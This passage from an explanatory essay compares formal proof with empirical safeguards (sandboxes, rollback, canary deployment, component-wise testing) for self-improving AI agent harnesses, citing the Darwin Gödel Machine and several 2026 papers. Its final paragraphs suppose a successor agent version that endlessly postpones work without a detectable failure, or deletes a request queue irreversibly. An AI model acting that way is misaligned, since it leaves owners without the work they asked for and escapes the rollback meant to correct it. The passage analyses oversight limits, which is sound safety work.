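This is a strong argument that tests are insufficient, but it does not show that proofs are available. Soares and Fallenstein treat formal logic as a starting point for research and expect practical systems to need methods for reasoning under uncertainty. A proof also needs a formal statement of the goal, which is easy to write for "version 2 answers every request in the queue" but not for "version 2 would do what its owner wants in any situation".

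### The case for tests, limited trials and rollback

Supporters of the empirical approach can reply that requiring proof would block almost every useful change to a system based on a language model. Developers already manage unproven software by limiting the damage from mistakes. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in sandboxes with time limits, and its archive recorded every change so the researchers could return to an earlier version. They reported no evidence of harmful behaviour and did not use the resulting agents in real software development.

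Other systems make individual changes easier to judge. *SafeEvolve* (2026) changes one component of an agent's harness at a time, tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, and stores the evidence and the information needed to undo the change. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recommends analysing each lasting change separately when one update alters several parts. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for rollback, separate tests that catch lost abilities, and canary deployment, in which a new version first serves a small share of users. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends reviewing an agent's new code before use.

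These methods work well if somebody notices a failure in time and can reverse it, as is usually the case when the average score falls. For example, if version 3 answers fewer requests correctly in a canary deployment, the owner can return to version 2 after little harm.

Endless postponement does not meet the first condition, because there is no moment of failure that would prompt a rollback. To create one, the owner needs to set a deadline or track a measure that falls as the work is put off. Rare situations may not meet the second condition. When the database fails and version 3 deletes the queue, the owner can reinstall version 2 within minutes, but the waiting requests are lost unless something outside the target kept a copy.
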